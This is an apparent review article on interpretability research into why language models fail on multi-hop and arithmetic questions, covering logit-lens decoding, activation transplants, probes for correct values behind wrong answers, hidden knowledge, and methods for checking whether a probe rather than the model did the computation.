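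Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already on the list and uses the words as context. That is mostly right, but 39% is high for a list without the correct numbers. A judge given "boron" can supply its atomic number, 5, itself. The question also names boron, so finding the word in the hidden states doesn't show that the model looked up its atomic number. The figures without a judge are therefore safer evidence of retrieval. They are also more encouraging than the 35% alone, since both addends were among DeepSeek V3's top ten numbers in 76.5% of cases.

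The researchers worked with compressed copies of both models, but the results changed little when they repeated the two-fact analysis on DeepSeek V3 at its original precision. The Jacobian lens found each value at the same layer and position as the logit lens, with success rates within two points. Kimi K2.5, a later model that Moonshot trained to reason in writing, gave similar results when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning.

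### Copying the dots from one run into another

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the numbers readable at the dots affect the answer by editing the key-value cache. In this cache, each layer of a transformer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later positions read through attention. The researchers replaced the filler tokens' vectors in one run, the target, with the corresponding vectors from another run, the donor.

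The target question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor question for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93, which is 162. If the model relies on what it computed at the dots, the transplant should make 162 more likely and 128 less likely. Over 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. The model printed the donor's answer for 13% of all pairs, and for 22% of the pairs where it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly.

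On 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the printed answer in 35% of pairs, but switched it to the donor's answer in only 6% of all pairs. Most of the other changes spoiled the calculation. The dots carry information that the model uses, but the target run can also draw on the original question, which conflicts with that information.

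The two-fact experiment is more precise. The researchers paired questions that share one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon, with 50 dots in each. Transplanting all 53 positions in the filler region raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens often read the first addend raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 and never produced a switch. Results were similar for the second addend at its own positions. This is good evidence that the lens finds the positions that affect the answer.

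It is weaker evidence about the number itself because, as with the song title in the Halo example, the copied positions could hold the word "iron" as well as 26. The two-fact transplants also used only pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly, so they show that these positions matter when the addition succeeds. The experiment did not test whether the readable addends influence the answer when the addition fails.

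### Where the wrong answers went wrong

The same decoding method works on runs where the model answered wrongly, because the researchers know what the intermediate result should have been. The table shows the share of runs in which that correct result was among the top two decoded numbers or words, without a judge and with ten dots as filler.

| What the method looked for | Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
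|---|---|---|---|
| Both addends, two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 34% | 55% |
| | Kimi K2 | 72% | 82% |
| Their sum | DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 2% |
| | Kimi K2 | 11% | 0.7% |
| The fact, one-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 81% | 72% |
| Name of the element, letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 77% | 84% |
| | Kimi K2 | 68% | 65% |
| Name of the capital, letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 58% | 48% |
| | Kimi K2 | 58% | 42% |

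In a typical successful run of the tungsten-plus-carbon example, 74 is readable at the early dots, 6 at later ones, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. In a typical failed run, 74 and 6 are still readable, but 80 is not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

The addends are easier to find when the model answers wrongly. One proposed explanation is that the sum no longer competes with them for the top two places. The Sonnet judge, which sees the whole list, recovered both of DeepSeek V3's addends about equally often after right answers (82%) and wrong ones (84%).

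The absence of the correct sum, 80, from the last layers partly restates that the answer was wrong, because close to the output the logit lens mostly shows what the model is about to print. It also doesn't show whether the model skipped the addition or did it badly and got 81. The presence of both addends is more informative, because the model could have answered wrongly without them.

Even so, the finding describes the failures as a group. In 45% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, at least one addend was not among the top two numbers, and in some of those runs the model may have failed to retrieve it. The filler does not explain the overall pattern, because DeepSeek V3's failed runs without filler also showed some trace of the addends and none of the sum.

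To answer a letter question, such as the second letter of element 74, a model has to find "tungsten" and then pick out the "u", and it can fail at either step. The element's name was about as readable from the hidden states when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so most of these failures probably happened in picking the letter. This evidence comes from only 49 wrong answers from DeepSeek V3 and 48 from Kimi K2.

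For capital cities, the name was less readable from the hidden states after wrong answers, by 10 points in DeepSeek V3 and 16 points in Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues infer that in some of these questions the model never retrieved the city. However, the list includes the capitals of Brazilian states and Chinese provinces, which a model might not know, and only for one-fact addition do they describe checking that the model could supply each fact separately. The models may therefore not have known some of the missing capitals, in which case those questions would not be examples of the compositionality gap.

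The lens may also have missed cities that the hidden states did encode, since it can only detect what lines up with words in the vocabulary. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about linear probes. But the same lens, applied to the same kind of question, found the city less often when the model failed, and this limitation alone would not obviously cause that difference.

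Decoding hidden states can therefore distinguish kinds of failure that the compositionality gap combines. So far, researchers have done this only for questions they chose, where the intermediate result is a single number or name they already knew to look for.

### Final answers that appear before the bridge

Retrieving two atomic numbers and then adding them fits a simple picture in which a model finishes one step before it starts the next. *Layer-Order Inversion*, a paper from January 2026, tests a strict version of that picture, which it calls the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, on longer chains. Under this hypothesis, each hop has its own layers, and the layers work in the order of the hops.

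A four-hop version of the Imagine question would ask for the capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the performer of Imagine. The answers to the four hops are Lennon, Ono, Japan and Tokyo. If the model resolves the hops strictly in order, Tokyo can't appear in the hidden states until the model has found the other three.

The experiments tested two fairly small models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those where it knows every hop. Calculated from the reported counts, the gap for Llama 3 was 41% on two-hop questions and 59% on both three-hop and four-hop questions. For GPT-J, it was 56%, 73% and 81%.

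They then applied Patchscopes to the correctly answered questions, at the last token of the starting entity ("Imagine") and the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became decodable. On Llama 3's two-hop questions, the bridge appeared at the starting entity around layer 4.6 on average and the answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 10.1, which is the expected order. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared around layer 4.2, before the first bridge at around layer 5.6, so Tokyo would have been decodable before Lennon. On three-hop questions, the answer appeared slightly after the first bridge but well before the second.

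The paper reports no inversion on two-hop questions on average, but in Llama 3 the answer appears strictly before the first bridge entity in 37% of individual two-hop questions. The share rises to 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop questions. These percentages exclude questions where Patchscopes missed one or both entities, including more than half of the correctly answered four-hop questions.

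There are reasons to be careful with this result. In GPT-J's four-hop averages, the first bridge appears around layer 5.4 and the answer around layer 9.5, so there is no inversion. *Layer-Order Inversion* also acknowledges that Patchscopes is noisy in the earliest layers and can name a common city or country by accident, which makes it more likely to produce "Tokyo" by chance than "Lennon". When the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the questions, the answer still came first in Llama 3, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8.

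The paper proposes that models first recall broadly and then extract an answer. In the early layers, the multilayer perceptrons retrieve many facts that fit the context, at several tokens at once. Words like "the capital of the country" already make some answers more likely before the model has worked through the chain, which would explain why Tokyo appears early. In deeper layers, attention gathers the information relevant to the answer and strengthens one candidate. In this account, finding the bridge and then the answer is the most probable of several parallel routes.

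To test whether such guesses affect the answer, the researchers ran each question normally and again with noise added to the starting entity. They copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the end of the question mattered more than those at the starting entity, and the difference grew on longer chains. Llama 3, the stronger model, relied much more on the starting entity, where a step-by-step lookup would begin.

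*Layer-Order Inversion* finds two differences between the successes and the failures where the model knew every hop. In the failures, entities from later hops are less often decodable in the early layers, especially at the end of the question. In the deep layers, the final answer does not clearly stand out and may be no more prominent than the bridge entities. In the example, Lennon might be decodable in the early layers while Tokyo barely is, and Japan and Tokyo might be about equally prominent in the deep layers.

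The weak answer in the deep layers is close to what we would see with any wrong output, for the same reason as the missing 80. The difference in the early layers is more informative because it arises long before the output is settled. It is still a correlation, since the researchers did not test whether strengthening the later entities in failed runs improved the answers. In their third group of questions, where the model also failed a single hop, even the first entity in the chain was much harder to decode. Failures from missing facts therefore look different inside the model from failures to combine known facts.

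Other experiments do find the steps in order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained a small model in which the logit lens showed strong evidence for the bridge by layer 5, before the second hop began. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested when a model needs the bridge by inserting the model's own representation of the correct bridge into a two-hop question at different layers. The second hop started reading the bridge in the middle layers, and a bridge inserted later came too late. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the second hop had finished reading the bridge by layer 24.

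These results are compatible with a model having Tokyo as a tentative answer at layer 4 but still needing Lennon by the middle layers to choose it over Paris or London. In that case, the order in which names become readable is a poor guide to the order in which the model needs them. A bridge that first became readable at layer 26 of 28 would be decodable but too late for the second hop.

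## Correct values behind wrong outputs in arithmetic, variable tracking and recall

In a chained question, researchers look for an intermediate result such as John Lennon. In simpler tasks, they can look for the correct final answer in runs where the model outputs something else. If they find it, the model may have failed after working out the answer. Brauer and colleagues found almost no trace of the correct sum when DeepSeek V3 added two facts wrongly, but probes trained on plain addition give different results.

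### The correct digit behind a wrong sum

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. It made 3,329 mistakes on almost 320,000 sums, about 1%. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of the mistakes, so the researchers concentrated on that digit, which is the first one the model prints. The hidden item here is therefore part of the final answer.

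The researchers trained probes on 70% of a set of 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong. Each probe read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model printed its result. Some probes learned to predict the digit the model was about to print, and others the correct digit. The probes were more accurate in later layers. In the last four or five of the model's 26 layers, the best probes predicted the printed digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit over 90% of the time. The hidden states showed no visible grouping by digit at layer 15, but by layer 25 they had formed clusters arranged in a rough circle. Probes that had to place the digits along a straight line did badly.

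The 90% figure covers both the sums the model got right and those it got wrong. But if it got half the test sums wrong, even a perfect score on the other half would leave about 80% for the wrong ones, so the correct digit was readable in most of the failures. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

The probes might have done the addition themselves, since the prompt contains both numbers. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, and these were right 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the digit. A probe that could add should therefore have succeeded at layer 5, but the probes for the correct sum became accurate only much deeper in the model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes were not simply adding. They think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that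 the model's output step fails to decode fully, and they do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

That seems right to me as a reading of the layer-5 test, which rules out only the simplest version of the worry.

With only 560 training examples, a probe might fail to learn addition from raw digits but still learn a small last step, such as whether to carry one into the hundreds.

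In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues looked for hidden intermediate results. They took addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, put in new three-digit numbers and had Gemma write each step as an equation. In one problem, Sarah buys 771, 611 and 505 pounds of flour and already has 758. Gemma gave the total as 2,745 instead of 2,645. Across 685 such steps, the best probes recovered the correct hundreds digit 80% to 90% of the time.

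The researchers also trained error detectors, which predict whether the printed digit will be right. A detector trained only on plain sums flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. After each flagged step they added "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and the start of the equation. The model corrected 21 of the 178 errors and kept the right digit in all 22 steps that had been flagged by mistake. With a more forceful message, "That's definitely wrong", it corrected 16 errors and changed one correct step to a wrong one. The right digit was usually readable inside the model, but a second attempt seldom produced it.

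### Detecting a wrong step without fixing the answer

For *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 1,400 partly worked solutions from them. In 900 of these, they deliberately gave one step a wrong result, such as a number ten times too large or one too high, and based the later steps on it. Four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then had to finish the problems. Qwen3-4B did this both with and without extended written reasoning.

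The probe in this study learned to detect whether an earlier step contained a planted error, so the hidden information it found is neither a correct intermediate value nor the final answer. A model could register that 30 looks out of place without having computed the correct value, 3. The paper's title therefore overstates what the probe can show about hidden correct values.

The probe detected errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. AUROC is the probability that a random solution with an error gets a higher score than a random one without, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. When Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC was still at least 0.91, so it did not depend on how one particular kind of error looks. Yet without extended reasoning, none of the models expressed any doubt in its 258 responses.

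However, the same probe could not predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with scores from 0.47 to 0.53. This evidence is weaker than the detection result, because an error counted as spoiling the answer only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem, and without extended reasoning the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean versions.

Goel and colleagues then let the probe trigger one of three responses. The totals for Qwen2.5-3B, over 65 solutions with planted errors, were:

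| Response to a warning | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four continuations and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling several continuations corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. Acting on the warnings therefore improved answers slightly, but the sampling method needed roughly ten times as much computation. The counts of changed answers are too small to show which method is best.

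Redoing the previous step cut the share of solutions that the probe flagged from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy did not improve by a comparable amount. Goel and colleagues interpret this to mean that the detected error did not necessarily cause the wrong answers, and they claim only that the error is decodable. The models also failed most of the problems without a planted error, so removing one could not have helped in many cases.

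Extended reasoning did not close the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's either. In Qwen3-4B, it left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged, while the share of correct answers on problems with planted errors fell from 28% to 1%. The responses averaged about 90 tokens, which is short for this mode, so the model may have been cut off before it reached an answer.

### A value the model only had to copy

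A model can also fail when it needs neither memory nor arithmetic. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls such a failure a procedural hallucination, meaning that the model answers wrongly even though the prompt fully determines the answer. In the paper's opening example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" in a long written trace and then reports 6 instead of 3.

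Their main experiments test recall rather than counting. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. In another, a single key takes three values in turn, and the model must give the first value. The hidden item is the final answer, which the prompt states. There are about 50 possible words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time. To make the task hard, the researchers scattered 12 copies of a competing wrong word through the filler.

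A linear probe was trained on half of 800 prompts to predict the correct word from the final-layer hidden state at the answer position. It was then tested on prompts from the other half where the model had chosen a wrong word from the list. All the results come from Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task | Length of filler | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 20% | 73.9% |
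| Two keys | 512 tokens | 0% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 tokens | 7% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 tokens | 0% | 12.4% |

The best result is 73.9%, compared with 2% by chance. The others are much lower, though still well above chance. A probe at a middle layer got only 8% in the best condition, so the correct word becomes readable at the answer position late in the forward pass.

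Karim and colleagues describe the value as present but not used, and they define this with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the correct word, H is the hidden state at the answer position, and Y is the word on the list that the model scores highest. A low ratio means that the hidden state contains information about the correct word that the model's choice does not reflect. "Used" has a different meaning here than in editing experiments, because the ratio compares how well the hidden state and the output predict the correct word and does not test what would happen if someone changed that word's representation.

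The value may also have influenced the output without getting the highest score. The model computes its output scores from the same final-layer state that the probe reads, so the correct word could have ranked second. A trained probe could pick out that second-ranked word by learning to discount the model's bias towards recent or repeated words. In a matching run with 256 tokens of filler, the strongest wrong word's raw score was on average about 1 point above the correct word's, which makes the wrong word roughly three times as likely. With 512 tokens, the average gap was nearly 6 points, which makes the wrong word about 300 times as likely, and the probe also did much worse.

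With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's accuracy on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can therefore copy the value when it is nearby. But restating the value gives the model the answer again, so the result doesn't show that the model could have used the copy that was readable in the failed run.

Karim and colleagues also copied activations from runs with harmless filler into failing runs. In each of three models, copying the output of one late attention layer restored between 18% and 36% of the correct word's lost lead, which helps to locate where the correct word enters a successful run. Models vary greatly in how easily they fail here. Gemma 2 2B, for example, got 99.5% of the two-key prompts right with 256 tokens of filler.

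### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Questions about single facts have no intermediate result to look for. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether models encode more such facts than they express. They too look for the final answer, but they do it by giving the model a question with a candidate answer and testing whether its hidden states indicate that the candidate is correct.

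They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K(q) = (1 / |Ω|) · Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

Here q is a question, and Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã. S is any method that uses the model to score an answer. The bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so K is the share of pairs ordered correctly. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is ordered correctly and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question.

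Each way of scoring a model's answers gives its own value of K. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can use hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

One question in the study is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers. P(True) is the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when asked to check it.

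| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders 3/8 of the pairs correctly. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs, but it scores even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so it would have rejected every candidate if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

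### A 40% gap and answers that never appeared

The study used about 1,700 questions and three models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was not among them. Another language model marked the answers, and its accuracy was above 99% when checked against human labels.

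The probe was a linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer. The training data for each question included a correct answer and a wrong one, both generated by the model. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions the model could answer so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just to recognise questions that are easy for the model.

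The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well for Llama. Asking a model to check a proposed answer can therefore reveal some of what it fails to generate.

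For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Random ranking would rarely put the correct answer first among so many candidates.

Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the sets of candidates that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%, so the missing answers had lowered accuracy by more than the probe raised it.

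These results concern whether the model recognizes a correct answer when given it. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed "Volvo Buses", so its success doesn't show that this name was present when the model printed "BMW". The results also leave open whether ranking an answer first amounts to knowing it.

The study covers only four relations, with one wording per question, and models of at most 9 billion parameters. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but the experiment tested only three. A trained combination of the output probabilities would also count as external and might close some of the gap, for example by correcting a bias towards famous names.

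### Is the knowledge hidden, or only hard to bring out?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, so the hidden knowledge here is the final yes-or-no answer. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes to all 1,200 questions. Its accuracy was 50% because half the conclusions were invalid.

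A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without any training. The model scored "yes" above "no" every time, usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised its accuracy to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the score difference.

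This correction cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers to a question, and moving a cut-off doesn't change that order. The probe in *Inside-Out* also beat P(True), which is similar to the score that Villuri and colleagues recommend. The tasks may explain the difference in results, since *Inside-Out* requires the model to recall facts from memory, while the other task supplies the premises in the prompt.

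It is harder to dismiss their finding that, when models had to write out conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. With carefully checked labels for the 4-billion-parameter model, the text features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, so the finding matters less when the answers are short names.

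The training data in *Inside-Out* could have caused a similar effect. The right answers were the model's most likely outputs and exactly matched the database's spelling, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The probe may have learned partly to prefer standard names, and the correct answers that the researchers added by hand are standard names. This could inflate the 9%, though it would not explain why the probe preferred "Volvo Buses" to an equally ordinary name like "BMW Group".

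Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, comes close to replicating the recognition result in a wider range of models. The method gives a model a question with candidate answers and uses its hidden states to identify which answer it recognises as correct. Across eight models from five families, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25, but it fell to 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models did not know. This supports the claim that hidden states indicate which answer is right when the model sees it, but doesn't show how much more information they contain than the outputs.

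*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with *Inside-Out*, suggests that many such facts are hard to recall rather than inaccessible. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without examining hidden states. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the text before it in the original article, and as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

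GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. A fact counted as not recalled if the model failed any of the four questions about it, so the failure figures include facts that the models could state in some other form. The models had more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. As in *Inside-Out*, recognising the answer was easier than producing it.

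Written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that the right prompt or context may draw out knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different facts and models.

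## Did the model compute the value, or did the decoder?

Suppose a model completes "37 times 24 is" with 878, but a probe recovers the correct product, 888, from its hidden states. The model may have computed 888 and then failed to output it. But if the hidden states encode 37 and 24, a powerful enough probe could multiply them itself, so its success would not show that the model computed the product.

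Sun and colleagues answered this objection for their addition probes by showing that the two numbers being added were readable many layers before their sum. Other decoding studies need their own evidence, and the evidence required depends on the type of decoder and on whether the hidden value is a calculated result or a fact.

### Why total information settles nothing

An obvious approach is to measure how much information the hidden state contains about the product. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that this cannot help. They were studying whether BERT, an early transformer, encodes grammar, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. They measured the information that a representation R carries about a label T as mutual information:

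I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The network computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, so the states can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different states, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the states, so the states contain exactly as much information as the sentence.

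Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For almost any setting of the weights, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. They also found no matching states in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the states at all positions in one layer.

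The prompt "37 times 24 is" determines the product, so the hidden state does too, whether the model prints 888 or 878. This holds even for a network with random weights, because the proof covers untrained models. Similarly, the title "Imagine" determines the performer, John Lennon, so a decoder with an encyclopedia could recover his name from the hidden state even if the model had no information about him.

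### Ease of extraction

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power would decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't. Decryption adds no information in the classical sense, yet it makes the plans readable. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted decoders:

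H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any decoder f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the hidden state, Y is the value we want to read, and f[x](y) is the probability that decoder f gives to the true value when given the state. H_V(Y) is the same score for decoders that aren't given the state. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information.

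For example, let Y be the hundreds digit of the product, with all ten digits equally likely. Without the state, the uncertainty about Y is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Suppose the best linear probe leaves 3.2 bits of uncertainty at layer 5 and 0.3 bits at layer 20. Usable information has risen from 0.1 to 3.0 bits, while total information has stayed at 3.3 bits. The layers in between have performed computation that a linear probe could not, which is evidence that the model computed the digit.

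Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that researchers who want to estimate total information should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and that there is no difference between reading the label and learning the task. But they also recommended that future research concentrate on ease of extraction, and their results support this. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT's states appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than simple word vectors, which is impossible in theory. The probes had to learn from limited data, so the experiment partly measured ease of extraction.

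The result now depends on which decoders V includes. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should mirror the part of the model that would use the information. Attention and the multilayer perceptrons both start by taking weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, so a linear probe reasonably approximates what the next layer could extract directly.

Even a linear probe can do some arithmetic. If a state encodes the partial products 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148 as quantities along two directions, the probe can get 888 from a weighted sum, even if the model never added them. The objection that the decoder computed the value therefore applies more to studies of addition than to studies of multiplication.

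### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Researchers train the same kind of probe again on randomly assigned labels and compare the scores.

In a hypothetical example, researchers train a probe to read from the hidden state at a song title whether the performer is British. They have 1,000 titles, each in several sentences, and use some of each title's sentences for training and the rest for testing. The probe scores 90%. They then label each title "British" or "not British" by coin toss and train a new probe on these labels. It scores 70%, although guessing would give 50%. The model can't have encoded the coin tosses, so the new probe must have memorised which label went with which title. The first probe's selectivity is the difference between the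 two scores, 90 − 70 = 20 points.

Hewitt and Liang ran this test on part-of-speech labels, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could have memorised nearly everything, even though it matched the linear probe's accuracy on the real labels. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels.

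Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 points on ELMo's second layer and 26.0 on its first, even though it was slightly less accurate on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word, which helps the probe predict both the real and the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

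A more serious problem in the multiplication example is that control tasks detect memorisation but not a probe that has learned to multiply. Such a probe will do well on pairs of numbers it has never seen, while no probe can predict random labels for new pairs. Its selectivity will therefore be high even if the model never computed the product.

One remedy is to measure what the hidden state adds to the inputs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B together with the hidden state, and another on B with zeros in place of the state:

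conditional performance = Perf([B; state]) − Perf([B; 0])

For "37 times 24", the first probe would read the hidden state and the second would read only the model's input vectors for the two numbers. If the second probe predicts 888 as well as the first, the first needed nothing from the hidden state beyond what the input vectors already provide. If only the first succeeds, the model has done at least part of the computation.

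Another control would be to probe for a result the model has no reason to compute, such as the product of the two numbers with their digits reversed, 73 × 42. If a probe of the same kind can be trained to predict that product equally well, the probe is probably doing the arithmetic itself.

Researchers can also design a control to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from written reasoning will lead a model to the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B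 and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

### Facts that the prompt does not contain

The name "John Lennon" can't be calculated from the word "Imagine", so a probe with no knowledge of music must get it from its training labels or from the model. If "Imagine" never appears in the probe's training data, the name must come from the model. Studies of bridge facts can therefore rule out the probe as the source by testing it on new entities. Studies of arithmetic lack this safeguard because a probe could learn to do the calculation itself.

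However, the model may supply something less specific than the fact. The state at "Imagine" might encode only that it is a British rock song from the early 1970s, which would be enough to rank Lennon above Beyoncé but not above Paul McCartney. The wrong candidates should therefore share the right one's obvious associations.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show how much a decoder can answer by association. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained a Llama 3 model on the biographies. They then used a second copy of Llama, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to try to read these attributes from the first model's states.

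When the names fitted the countries, the second copy got the country right 72% of the time. But an ordinary Llama that saw only the text, not the first model's states, was right 36% of the time, because names hint at nationality. The researchers then shuffled the attributes so that the names no longer gave hints, and trained the first model on the new biographies. The second copy's score fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the first model had been trained on.

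### How exposed each decoder is

Trained probes are the decoders most likely to compute the value themselves, because training on labeled values can give them a computation that the model did not perform. This risk grows with the size of the probe and the number of training examples, and it is greatest for simple calculations.

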